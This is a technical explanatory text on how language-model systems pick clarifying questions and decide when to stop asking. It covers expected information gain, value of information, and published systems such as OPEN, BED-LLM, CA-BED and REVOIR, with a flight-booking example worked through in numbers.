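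EIG is the average logarithm of the ratio on the left, so it is also the average logarithm of the ratio on the right, which works out as

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(y \mid q) - \sum_w P(w)\,H(y \mid w, q)$$

This version takes the program's uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the program were given the traveller's weights. The difference is the part of the uncertainty that comes from not having those weights.

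Suppose the question is "Would you pay $150 to save three hours?" and the language model estimates the chance of a "yes" at 0.1 for the price-minded traveller, 0.9 for the time-minded one and 0.5 for the balanced one.

| Traveller | Probability now | Chance of "yes" | Probability after "yes" | Probability after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-minded | 0.056 | 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.196 |
| Time-minded | 0.667 | 0.9 | 0.806 | 0.261 |
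| Balanced | 0.278 | 0.5 | 0.187 | 0.543 |
| Entropy of the belief (bits) | 1.13 | | 0.76 | 1.44 |

The overall chance of a "yes" is 0.744, so the average entropy after the answer is 0.744 × 0.76 + 0.256 × 1.44 = 0.93 bits, and the question gains about 0.20 bits. The second form gives the same gain, since the answer's entropy is 0.82 bits, of which 0.62 would remain even if the weights were known. A "no" would increase uncertainty about the weights, because it contradicts the leading hypothesis. A single answer can do this, but the average gain over all answers is never negative.

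A question provides no information about which kind of traveller is answering if every kind is equally likely to give each answer. All three travellers would answer "yes" to "Do you want to arrive safely?" The answer to "Were you born in an odd-numbered month?" has a full bit of uncertainty, but the probability of a "yes" is the same for all three. A program that chose questions only by how unpredictable their answers were would therefore choose the question about birthdays over the one about $150.

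EIG is measured in bits whatever the question's format, so it can also compare a yes-or-no question with a multiple-choice one. Tiwari and colleagues' GUIDE uses it to choose among different types of question. EIG counts everything the program learns from an answer, whereas value of information depends on whether the answer changes the booking.

### When the model overstates the answers

EIG estimates are only as accurate as the answer probabilities behind them. If the true probabilities are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 but the language model gives 0.01, 0.99 and 0.5, the estimated gain from the $150 question rises from 0.20 to about 0.39 bits. If the program also updates with these exaggerated probabilities, its log-loss improves by only about 0.07 bits on average, roughly a third of the 0.20 bits available, because the updates sometimes put too much confidence in a wrong conclusion.

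Exaggeration can also change which question is chosen. If the model exaggerates more on some topics than on others, ranking questions by EIG favours the topics on which it is most overconfident. Better calibration should therefore lead to better questions, but it may not be enough on its own. In tests on choosing biology experiments, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that better-calibrated beliefs improved the choice only when a program computed and maximised EIG.

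### Letting the algorithm decide what to ask

In OPEN, the system by Handa and colleagues, an algorithm selects each question and GPT-4 puts it into words. For news recommendations, GPT-4 first lists ten potentially relevant features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. The prior on each feature's weight is a bell curve centred on zero, wider for features ranked higher. Each question compares two imaginary articles, each described by two of the ten features. There are only 990 such comparisons, so the program can check them all and select the one with the highest EIG. GPT-4 then turns that comparison into a question and writes an example article for each side.

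After each answer, the program reweights its particles with the Bradley–Terry formula, fits a Gaussian to them and draws a new set from it. This avoids the duplicates that ordinary resampling produces, but the new belief distribution always has a single peak, even if the reweighted particles had several.

OPEN's evaluation is unusual in this field because real people answered questions about their own tastes. Handa and colleagues recruited between 39 and 48 people for each of six versions through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person answered questions for five minutes and then chose one *New York Times* article from each of 15 pairs. The score was the improvement in predicting those choices since the start of the conversation, summed over time, so learning earlier raised a method's score.

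The full system scored highest, and the other versions show where its advantage came from:

| Who chose the questions | Who predicted the choices | Result compared with full OPEN |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, worded by GPT-4 | GPT-4, from the transcript | Lower, so the explicit weights helped with prediction |
| GPT-4, comparisons only | Explicit weights | Lower, so choosing by EIG helped |
| Algorithm, shown as raw lists of features | Explicit weights | Lower, so the wording helped |
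| GPT-4, open-ended questions | GPT-4, from the transcript | Lower, but well above both versions in which GPT-4 predicted from comparisons |

The last row suggests that open-ended answers carried more information than comparisons, and that OPEN compensated for using comparisons with better inference. OPEN's formula could not use free text, so the study did not combine open-ended questions with explicit weights. LILO and the other systems that turn remarks into evidence try to combine the two.

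The differences call for some caution because, with about 40 people making 15 choices each, chance alone gives each version's accuracy a standard error of roughly two percentage points. The study also covered only one domain and the GPT-4 of early 2024. A score that accumulates over time may also favour comparisons, because people answer them by clicking, which is quicker than typing.

Participants' opinions of the questions were a poor guide to how useful the questions were. Participants thought the comparisons chosen by GPT-4 had covered their preferences well, but rated the coverage much lower after seeing the test articles. Their own rankings of the ten features also predicted their choices poorly. Some who got open-ended questions complained of repetition, and one felt the chatbot had its own "agenda".

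### Letting the model write the candidates

OPEN can search every question because its questions all have the same form. Most questions worth asking do not fit a list of ten features, and nobody can compute the EIG of every possible sentence. Instead, a language model can write a few candidates and the program can pick the best, as APRICOT does with questions about groceries. *From Prompts to Posteriors* uses fifteen candidates per turn in 20 Questions. When only two hypotheses remain, the program asks about one of them.

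*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) describes an early version for shopping. A simulated customer, played by GPT-4, wants one of ten similar products, such as HDMI cables. GPT-4 also writes eight yes-or-no questions each turn and judges whether a "yes" or a "no" would fit each product's description, scoring an answer 1 if it fits and 0 if it doesn't. The program asks the question that should leave the least uncertainty, then rules out every product that the answer contradicts.

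Over 150 shopping tasks, this program did better after three questions than two baselines did after four. In one baseline, GPT-4 asked questions without restrictions, and in the other it reasoned about the best question before asking it. All three versions identified the product from the answers in the same way, so the difference came from the questions. Ten equally likely products amount to 3.3 bits of uncertainty, so little remained to learn by the fourth question.

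If the hypothesis fully determines the answer, EIG equals the entropy of the answer, because no uncertainty about the answer remains once the hypothesis is known. The best question then splits the remaining products in half. This assumption suits a question about the length of a cable, but it suits questions about taste much less well, because two people with the same preferences may still answer differently. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also assumed that the customer wanted exactly one product and placed no value on the others. The program still beat both baselines when they scored the result by how many attributes the chosen product shared with the target.

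### One turn of BED-LLM

*BED-LLM*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes a system that uses graded answer probabilities and has no list of possible targets. In 20 Questions, each turn goes like this:

1. The language model proposes a varied list of up to 15 hypotheses that fit the conversation so far.
2. The program checks each one against every earlier answer. It discards a hypothesis if the model gives any of those answers a probability below 0.2 under that hypothesis.
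3. Survivors from the previous turn stay on the list if they also fit the newest answer. If the list is too short, the model proposes more, for up to three rounds.
4. Every remaining hypothesis gets the same probability.
5. The model sees these hypotheses and writes 15 questions that should divide them roughly evenly.
6. For each question and each hypothesis, the model gives the probability of every answer. The program computes the EIG and asks the best question.

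The estimate in the last step is the second form of EIG, with a plain average over the $N$ hypotheses $\theta_n$:

$$\widehat{\text{EIG}}(q) = H\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(y \mid \theta_n, q)\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H\big(P(y \mid \theta_n, q)\big)$$

Judging fifteen questions against fifteen hypotheses takes 225 judgements per turn, and both parts of the formula use the same judgements. Computing the full EIG therefore takes no more calls than computing the entropy of the answer. The estimate also seems to need few hypotheses. In one game, five candidate questions ranked in the same order with 10 hypotheses as with 85.

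The two forms of EIG are equal only if all the probabilities come from one consistent belief, and a language model's often do not. The result can therefore depend on whether the program uses the model's probabilities for each hypothesis after each answer or for each answer under each hypothesis. *BED-LLM* recommends measuring uncertainty over whichever set of possibilities is simpler, usually the answers, because a model can spread its probability sensibly over "yes" and "no" but not over every paragraph that might describe someone's taste in films.

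### What BED-LLM's parts contribute

The experiments used three sets of 100 targets and six models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The table shows the success rates after 20 questions, averaged over the six models.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| BED-LLM | 86% | 74% | 52% |
| Picks the question with the highest answer entropy | 76% | 55% | 42% |
| Splits the hypotheses evenly, all-or-nothing answers | 75% | 52% | 40% |
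| Measures uncertainty over hypotheses, not answers | 61% | 39% | 28% |
| Language model picks from the same kind of candidates | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| Language model reasons, then asks | 44% | 41% | 34% |
| Language model asks directly | 36% | 28% | 27% |
| BED-LLM without the check against earlier answers | 33% | 29% | 18% |

In the last row, which omits the check, writing and scoring questions worked about as well as direct prompting, or worse. Language models kept proposing hypotheses that the conversation had already ruled out. In one game, GPT-4o-mini suggested Rosa Parks and Angela Davis after hearing that the person was male. When the model generated hypotheses independently, it also repeated a few famous names. Vincent van Gogh was prominent among 200 samples in one test.

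Choosing questions by computing EIG also scored 22 to 39 percentage points higher than leaving the choice to the model's judgement. Subtracting the uncertainty that remains under each hypothesis added 9 to 20 points over using the answer's entropy alone. *BED-LLM* gives the example of asking whether someone prefers thrash metal to death metal. The program cannot predict the answer, but it could hardly do so even if it knew which celebrity the person was, so the answer would do little to identify them.

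The model judged each answer without the conversation in its prompt. Adding the conversation lowered success in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. Cui and Lin's bargaining agent did need the conversation, but a model can interpret a "yes" to a question such as "Is this person European?" from the question alone.

For preferences, BED-LLM's check against earlier answers carries the same risk as the cut-off in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. In the flight example, a "no" to the $150 question would eliminate the time-minded traveller, whose chance of saying "no" was 0.1, although Bayes' rule gives that traveller a posterior probability of 0.261. The check also ignores differences among the hypotheses that pass, so one that gave the observed answer a probability of 0.25 counts as much as one that gave it 0.95. Because BED-LLM uses graded probabilities to choose a question but treats the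 answer as pass or fail, the information gain it computes does not exactly match the gain from its update.

### Film tastes, smaller models and running time

The film experiment is closer to preference elicitation. OpenAI's o3 wrote 200 taste profiles from real MovieLens ratings, and a language model played the person each profile described. BED-LLM asked five multiple-choice questions, always with "none of the above" as an option. Each turn it compared eight candidate questions and aimed for at least five hypotheses. The model wrote these candidates from the conversation alone, without seeing the hypotheses, because with so few it might write questions that fit only those.

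The model playing the viewer then rated ten recommended films from 1 to 5. *BED-LLM* reports higher ratings for its method than for direct prompting or choosing by answer entropy. The benefit was clearest when the questioner and the simulated viewer came from different model families. Direct prompting was a stronger competitor here than in 20 Questions, and choosing by answer entropy did not improve on it. This is the same failure as in the birthday example, because a question about taste can have an unpredictable answer that provides little information about which films to recommend.

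Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* when they ran BED-LLM with a small open-weight model, Gemma 4 E4B. BED-LLM did only modestly better than the same model with reasoning switched on, and in some categories it did worse than the model with reasoning switched off. They suspect that the small model could not supply good hypotheses or good answer probabilities. Games also took 2,376 seconds (about 40 minutes) on average.

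Their own approach moves the EIG computation into training. GPT-5 supplies answer probabilities for a fixed list of 200 animals, and the small model learns to write questions with a high EIG on that list. It then asks questions without computing EIG, taking 39 seconds per game, and it solved more games than BED-LLM in most categories. A version trained on guessing diseases also asked better questions in simulated medical consultations, raising the accuracy of the final diagnosis from 84.8% to 90.2% in specialties it had not trained on. But *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), which trains a model to imitate a program that maximises EIG, found no transfer to a task left out of training.

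### Looking more than one question ahead

Choosing the best single question can miss a good pair, as Boutilier pointed out. The answer to "Is your company paying?" may reveal little about a traveller's weights but make the next question far more informative. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by simulating the conversation. For each candidate question, a language model sorts the remaining possibilities into those that imply "yes" and those that imply "no". It then writes follow-up questions for each branch, and the process repeats for up to three steps. The program adds up the information gained along each path and averages over the follow-ups. It also penalizes uneven splits more than EIG does, because EIG did not separate good questions from mediocre ones sharply enough.

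With GPT-4 and a list of the possible answers, the method raised the success rate from 50.5% to 71.2% on common items in 20 Questions, from 72.3% to 88.0% on a set of medical dialogues, and from 43.7% to 67.3% on technical troubleshooting. The headline average gain of 38.1% is relative. The average gain over all five models and five datasets is about 11 percentage points.

Every answer in this system eliminates possibilities completely. Hu and colleagues point out the weakness themselves: a patient without a fever may still have COVID-19. They suggest a Bayesian update as the remedy, and Arnould, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *CA-BED*, built a system that uses one. A language model writes down the probability of each answer under each hypothesis, and the program then softens the number:

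$$P'(y \mid h) = \epsilon\,P(y \mid h) + (1 - \epsilon)$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.7, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.93 and a probability of 0.1 becomes 0.37. A "yes" to the $150 question would then favour the time-minded traveller over the price-minded one by 2.5 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. No single answer can favour one hypothesis over another by more than 3.3 to 1. The softened values for "yes" and "no" add up to 1.3 instead of 1, but this doesn't affect the posterior because the total is the same for every hypothesis.

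CA-BED also looks ahead, with three candidate questions at each of two levels, which gives up to 36 branches per turn when answers are yes or no. Hu and colleagues average over the follow-up questions, but CA-BED uses the best one because that is the one it would ask. The program can store the answer probabilities and reuse them across branches, because they depend only on the question and the hypothesis. It stops when one hypothesis reaches 80% probability.

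Arnould and colleagues tested the system with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 111 items in 20 Questions and on 100 murder mysteries with five suspects each, so random guessing would solve 20% of the mysteries. They implemented Uncertainty of Thoughts as CA-BED with probabilities of only 0 or 1 and no softening.

| Method | Murder mysteries solved | 20 Questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 27.6% | 57.7% |
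| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 29.0% | 60.4% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts, softened | 33.0% | 90.1% |
| CA-BED | 46.0% | 82.9% |
| CA-BED with multiple-choice questions | 38.0% | 89.2% |

Softening alone accounts for the whole improvement in 20 Questions, where facts are mostly clear and the main risk is that one wrong answer eliminates the right item. It also lengthened the games, from 7.2 questions on average to 12.8. When two other models wrote the questions, CA-BED beat the softened version by 4 and 7 points, so neither method is reliably better in 20 Questions. Graded probabilities seem to matter more in the mysteries, where a clue can fit several suspects to different degrees. CA-BED leads there by 13 points, a little under two standard errors. Preferences are probably more like the mysteries than 20 Questions, since most remarks fit several kinds of traveller to some extent.

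Arnould and colleagues also gave the finished transcripts to a stronger reasoning model and had it name the answer. It solved 94.9% of the mysteries and 94.6% of the guessing games from the direct prompting transcripts, compared with 43.0% and 85.6% from CA-BED's. Direct prompting had apparently drawn out enough information, but the model asking the questions failed to use it. Arnould and colleagues suggest that direct prompting often included explicit guesses, which make the answer easy to identify once the other side confirms them. This can only partly explain the result, because a model whose correct guess had been confirmed should normally have won the game itself. The results suggest that direct prompting might have benefited more from a model that was better at inferring the answer from the transcript than from better questions.

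### Problems that EIG cannot repair

EIG can only rank the questions that the language model proposes. If the model writes eight questions about seats and meals, the program will pick the best of those, even if a question about money would have revealed more. Piriyakulkij and colleagues note that their method becomes ordinary prompting when there is only one candidate per turn. If the best question in a pool has an EIG of only 0.02 bits, the pool is probably a bad one and the program could ask the model for more questions, although a low score can also mean that there is little left to learn.

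The score can also be misleading when the list of hypotheses is too narrow. Kriz and colleagues trained one version of their model on a list of 100 mammals and then had it guess animals of all kinds. On that list, "Is it a mammal?" has an EIG of about zero, although it is a very useful question when the animal could be of any kind. The resulting model did worse on non-mammals than one without any training, and worse on mammals than one trained on a mixed list. Similarly, if all of an elicitation system's hypotheses assume that the traveller flies alone, it will give questions about children a score near zero.

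Vague wording is harder to detect. "Would you pay more for a faster flight?" could mean $10 or $500. If the model's answer probabilities reflect that ambiguity, EIG falls and the program ranks a clearer question higher. But if they reflect only one reading and the traveller has another in mind, EIG stays high and the answer misleads the program. Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem when their options overlap. In the murder mysteries, using multiple-choice questions lowered CA-BED's success rate from 46.0% to 38.0%, apparently because the model could not write mutually exclusive options.

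People may also be unable to answer. A language model playing a time-minded traveller will always give an answer about $150 for three hours, but a real traveller may never have thought about it. Suppose that 40% of travellers of every kind answer at random. The chances of a "yes" become 0.26, 0.74 and 0.5, and the gain falls from 0.20 to 0.06 bits. The program would still calculate 0.20 unless someone had measured how real people respond. In OPEN's study, the people who saw raw lists of features got comparisons that the same algorithm had chosen by the same EIG, and one of them reported being "thoroughly confused". The EIG calculation assumed that everyone would understand the questions, so it did not lower their scores to account for confusion.

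## The cost of a question and the decision to stop asking

The question about paying $150 should gain 0.20 bits, but the traveller has to read it, think about it and reply. Before that, the program may have to call a language model hundreds of times to choose the question. An engineer can cut this computation, and the traveller will notice only a shorter wait. The traveller's effort is harder to reduce, because it depends on how many questions the program asks and how hard they are.

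### Counting model calls

Suppose the program has $N$ hypotheses and $Q$ candidate questions, each with $A$ possible answers. The model writes the candidate questions in one call. Scoring the traveller's latest reply takes $N$ calls, one per hypothesis. Predicting the answers takes another $NQ$ calls if the model gives the probabilities of all the answers to a question at once, or $NQA$ if it judges each answer separately. Open-ended questions have no list of answers, so the model must write a reply for every pair of hypothesis and question, then score each reply against every hypothesis.

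The table shows the totals for five candidate questions with two possible answers each.

| Method | Calls per turn | 3 hypotheses | 200 hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed questions, all answers in one call | 1 + N + NQ | 19 | 1,201 |
| Closed questions, one call per answer | 1 + N + NQA | 34 | 2,201 |
| Open questions, simulated replies | 1 + N + NQ + N²Q | 64 | 201,201 |
| Reply parsed once, questions from templates | 2 | 2 | 2 |

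The last row roughly describes Tiwari and colleagues' GUIDE, apart from its search for new features. One language model call turns a remark into a score for each feature, and a formula applies those scores to all 200 particles. The program picks the best question from a set of templates, and the language model then puts only that one into words. This approach works only where a formula can predict the answers, as Bradley–Terry does for a choice between two options.

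Another way to save calls is to put many hypotheses into one prompt. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists up to 100 animals and has the model predict the answer for all of them together. The model's judgement of one hypothesis may then influence its judgement of the next. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tried both approaches with a simulated robot that makes breakfast. The robot satisfied 55.8% of a new person's preferences when one call rated all 16 possible preferences. It satisfied 56.0% when each possible preference had a separate call and the ratings were added up over the conversation, so using a single call caused no measurable loss here.

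Programs can also store results, as APRICOT does with its answer probabilities. The breakfast robot's program can keep a running total for each hypothesis and add a score for each new exchange. But the prompt for that score includes an instruction to consider all of the person's responses, so early answers may count more than once.

Each dropped hypothesis saves $Q$ calls in the next round of predictions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* uses one call per hypothesis to check it against the whole conversation, however long, and discards those that score below 0.2. Training can remove even more work. Cui and Lin's imitator outputs its belief in a single pass, whereas BOND draws 16 samples, but the imitator's Brier score is worse. Kriz and colleagues' trained questioner does not compute EIG at all.

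A program can make independent calls at the same time, so 1,201 calls need not take 1,201 times as long as one, though they do cost far more. None of this computation determines whether to ask the traveller a question at all.

### What an answer is worth

EIG cannot settle that, because it measures uncertainty and not the quality of the booking. Value of information (VoI) measures how much a question should improve the decision. Let $V(b)$ be the expected utility of the best flight $x$ under belief $b$:

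$$V(b) = \max_x \sum_w b(w)\,U_w(x)$$

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

Here $b_y$ is the belief after answer $y$. VoI is in units of utility, so the program can subtract the cost of asking, $c$, and ask only if the result is positive.

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the two flights now have more extreme scores on low price and short journey, (1, 0) for the cheap one and (0, 1) for the fast one. The beliefs about the traveller are the same as before, and the program must decide whether to ask about the $150.

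| Situation | Probability | Cheap flight | Fast flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| After "yes" | 0.744 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| After "no" | 0.256 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The fast flight is best whatever the traveller answers. Its expected utility after the answer averages 0.744 × 0.74 + 0.256 × 0.52 = 0.68, the same as before the question. The question yields 0.20 bits of information but has no value for this booking, although the answer might help with a later one.

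The program could also ask, "Do you always buy the cheapest ticket?", with the chance of a "yes" being 0.9 for the price-minded traveller, 0.05 for the time-minded one and 0.1 for the balanced one. The EIG of this question is only 0.16 bits. But after a "yes", which has a probability of one in nine, the cheap flight is better by 0.545 to 0.455, a difference of 0.09. The VoI is 0.09 ÷ 9 = 0.01. A program that maximised EIG would choose the $150 question, while one that maximised VoI would choose the cheapest-ticket question, as long as asking costs less than 0.01.

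If the program booked the fast flight now, only the price-minded traveller would lose by it, and the expected regret would be 0.056 × 0.6 = 0.033. No questions about these weights can be worth more than that, because even perfect knowledge of the weights would improve the booking by only 0.033 in expectation. It therefore makes sense to stop when expected regret is small enough, as Chajewska and colleagues do, and checking this takes less computation than calculating the VoI of every candidate question.

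Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that VoI becomes EIG when the reward for acting is the logarithm of the probability that the program assigned to the true hypothesis. EIG is thus the right measure when certainty is the only goal. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a benchmark for the opposite case, where each task is an optimisation problem and only a person knows some of the facts. A solver computes the regret of not knowing each fact, so no annotator has to judge which questions were worth asking.

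VoI as defined above accounts for only the next question, the weakness that Boutilier pointed out. The $150 question is worth nothing alone, and the cheapest-ticket question is worth 0.01. But a plan to ask about the $150 first, and ask the other question only after a "no", is worth 0.025 and takes 1.26 questions on average. If each question costs 0.012, a program that looks one step ahead will book the fast flight immediately, although the plan would give a net gain of about 0.01.

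### Budgets, thresholds and stakes

Simpler stopping rules don't estimate the value of an answer. A program can ask a fixed number of questions, or continue until its leading hypothesis reaches a set probability. With a 90% threshold, the program in the example would keep questioning the traveller because it is only 67% sure of the time-minded hypothesis, even if no answer could change the booking. GUIDE's rule is more closely tied to the decision, since it stops when its ranking of the options has settled.

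Dong and colleagues compared such rules with VoI. At each turn, their program computes the VoI of a few closed questions, subtracts a fixed cost per question and asks the best one if the result is positive. One of their tests used the flight data from Lin and colleagues' booking game. The program saw five of a customer's past choices and then had to choose among three new flights. It could first ask multiple-choice questions, each about a single aspect of the customer's preferences. These are the results with GPT-4.1:

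| Method | Questions | Reward | Net of 0.01 per question | Net of 0.05 per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Model decides when to ask | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Always two questions | 2 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Always four questions | 4 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ask until 90% confident | 2.82 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| VoI, with cost set to 0.01 | 1.49 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
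| VoI, with cost set to 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

VoI got the same reward with 1.5 questions as the fixed rule got with four. Some of that comes from better questions, since VoI also chooses what to ask. In the last column, where questions really cost 0.05, the program did better with the cost set to 0.01 (0.28) than with the correct cost (0.25). With the correct cost it stopped too soon, which can happen when a rule looks only one question ahead.

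VoI also takes the stakes into account. In another test, a correct guess at an animal was worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10, with the same cost per question. In a hand-picked pair of examples from the paper, VoI stopped the animal game after eight questions with the right guess, while a 90% confidence threshold kept it going for 17. In the medical case, the threshold stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis, while VoI asked 13 and got it right. The examples reflect a general limitation of a confidence threshold, which stays the same however serious a mistake would be.

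Thresholds also need tuning. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best alternative to VoI in these guessing games was a 90% threshold when the cost per question was low, a fixed five questions at a cost of 0.05, a 50% threshold at 0.10, and no questions at 0.20. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tuned a threshold on how concentrated the belief was, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best value ranged from 0.25 to 0.85 depending on the language model and on whether users could correct a wrong answer.

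Dong and colleagues report that VoI matched or beat the best tuned baseline in 18 of 20 conditions. That count is a little generous, since their tables include several small losses. With GPT-4.1, for example, VoI scored 14.14 and a fixed 20 questions scored 14.40. The two large losses came when the cost per question was high. At a cost of 0.20, VoI had a net score of −0.96, so asking nothing would have scored higher.

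One likely reason is the way the program updates its belief. It adds an imagined answer to the conversation and gets new probabilities from the language model instead of using Bayes' rule. Under Bayes' rule, the updated beliefs, weighted by how likely each answer is, would average out to the current belief, but a language model doesn't guarantee this. If the model gives more confident probabilities after every imagined answer, every question will look useful, and the program will ask too many. The method is described as parameter-free, but someone still has to choose $c$, and these experiments did not measure the cost of a question to a real person.

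### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system, REVOIR, handles requests and answers in ordinary language. Its hypotheses are sentences about what the user wants. For the ambiguous question "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?", one hypothesis might be that the user means the 1947 film and another that they mean the 1994 remake. A turn goes like this:

1. The language model proposes five hypotheses, keeping or dropping earlier ones.
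2. It rates from 0 to 10 how well each hypothesis fits the whole conversation. The program divides each rating by the total to get a probability.
3. The model writes five clarifying questions. For each question and each hypothesis, it plays a user with that intent and writes a short reply.
4. After each simulated reply, the program updates the ratings, and the model writes the answer it would now give. The model then rates how well that answer would serve each hypothesis.
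5. The program averages these ratings and subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the reply. The best result is the value of asking.
6. It calculates the value of answering immediately in the same way, and asks the question only if asking has the higher value.

The ratings are quasi-likelihoods, and on this task they are conservative. A hypothesis that the conversation strongly supports gets 10 and one that it neither supports nor contradicts gets 5, so the odds between them never exceed 2 to 1.

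The cost of a message is zero up to a word budget and then rises steadily. At twice the budget it reaches 1, the reward for a perfect answer. The calculation ignores the cost of computation, on the view that users' effort matters much more than tokens.

The table shows results on 380 test cases with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. A language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. A paraphrase of the correct answer scored only 0.619, so the useful range of scores is narrow. The information-gain version is REVOIR with EIG in place of VoI. ReAct is a prompted agent that writes a line of reasoning before each step.

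| Method | Questions, answer final | Score | Questions plus corrections, user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Threshold on the belief | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Information gain, smallest budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, largest budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
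| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |

With this model, REVOIR reduced the number of questions more than it improved the answers. On the smallest budget, it scored about the same as ReAct while asking half as many questions, but it used about 10,600 tokens compared with ReAct's 2,600. With larger models, its final answers were also better than ReAct's.

The token count is surprisingly low. Taken literally, the steps above need 25 simulated replies per turn, each followed by five new ratings, a new answer and five ratings of that answer. That makes 300 outputs per turn. Over a conversation with two questions, 10,600 tokens would allow only about 12 per output. Either the program combines many of these steps in one call or the count excludes some of them.

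In the household test, a simulated robot cooked breakfast for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of the preferences of people whose profiles were among the examples in its prompt, and 56.0% for new people. A policy fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44.1% and 42.9%, respectively. REVOIR asked roughly two questions, while the fine-tuned policy asked nearly ten. REVOIR's result for new people is the fairer figure, because its prompt already contained the right profiles for the first group.

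It isn't clear how much of this success comes from VoI. In one version, each hypothesis was a complete profile of the person. Without examples in the prompt, that version satisfied 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than ReAct. A version that kept a separate probability for each of 16 preferences satisfied 49% to 51%, with the same stopping rule and about the same number of questions. Changing the form of the belief therefore added about 15 percentage points. No version used information gain on this task, so VoI can't be compared with it here.

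An agent that always asked put 22 questions to each person but still satisfied only 51% of preferences. An agent that knew the true preferences satisfied 65.5%, so REVOIR had room to improve when it stopped asking. It stopped even though each question lowered the score by only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1, so it must have estimated that more questions would bring almost no benefit.

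### Corrections in place of questions

Acting is worth more if the person can object afterwards. In the flight example, the program could propose the fast flight before paying for it. Only the price-minded traveller, one in 18, has a reason to object, whereas every traveller would have to answer a question. Even a question that revealed the traveller's type perfectly would therefore be worse than proposing the flight, unless a correction took more than 18 times as much effort as an answer.

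REVOIR includes this possibility in the value of acting:

$$V_{\text{act}} = R_{\text{now}} + (1 - p_{\max})\,(R_{\text{corrected}} - c_{\text{correction}})$$

$R_{\text{now}}$ is the expected reward for the current answer, $R_{\text{corrected}}$ is the expected reward for a second attempt after a correction, and $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the leading hypothesis. The program estimates the probability that the user will object as $1 - p_{\max}$. This estimate can be far too high when several hypotheses lead to the same action. For the traveller, it is 33% instead of 5.6%, because the balanced traveller would accept either flight.

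REVOIR asked fewer questions on every budget when users could correct its answers. On the smallest budget, it asked 1.0 questions instead of 1.9, though corrections brought the total to 2.2. On the largest, the total fell from 5.6 questions to 3.9 questions and corrections combined. The threshold rule asked more questions, 9.9 instead of 3.9, because it cannot account for possible corrections.

Relying on corrections works only if people notice mistakes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had volunteers judge 18 final answers that the simulated user had rejected, and the volunteers accepted ten of them. In several cases the answer looked fine but conflicted with what the simulated user was supposed to have meant. A real person might therefore leave some errors uncorrected. Corrections also come too late when an action can't be undone, such as buying a non-refundable ticket.

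Sometimes a program can avoid both questions and corrections by covering several possibilities. When it was asked about *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from several versions. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than every method that asked questions. The scoring favoured such lists because it didn't penalise length, but showing a traveller two flights is often reasonable.

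### Whose effort and whose benefit

A rule based on average benefit can neglect people with unusual tastes. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies this with a simple model. Each person has $n$ yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, with some random variation. The program asks about $k$ preferences and guesses the rest. If $B$ guesses are wrong, the person's utility is $n - k - B$, so answering a question lowers utility by as much as a wrong guess does.

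Suppose there are six preferences, no random variation, and 90% of people belong to the larger group. Asking each person one question would reveal their group and give everyone a utility of 5. If the program instead asks nothing and assumes the majority's tastes, 90% of people have a utility of 6 and the rest have 0. The average is 5.4, so asking nothing is optimal, although it gets every preference of the minority wrong. The price-minded traveller is in the minority's position when the program books the fast flight without asking.

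Park and colleagues also used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi to test guessing each person's two favorites, with each question counting as 0.3 of a wrong guess. Four questions gave the highest average utility. As the measure gave more weight to people who were badly served, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten. On average, asking was worthwhile only from the third question on, so a program that compared asking one more question with asking none would probably have asked none.

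## GUIDE, a complete system from first message to recommendation

GUIDE (Generative Utility Inference and Decision Engine) combines most of the parts described so far. It keeps particles over preference weights, turns free text into evidence, compares different kinds of question by EIG and decides when to stop. Tiwari and colleagues published it in September 2026 and tested it on recommending investment portfolios.

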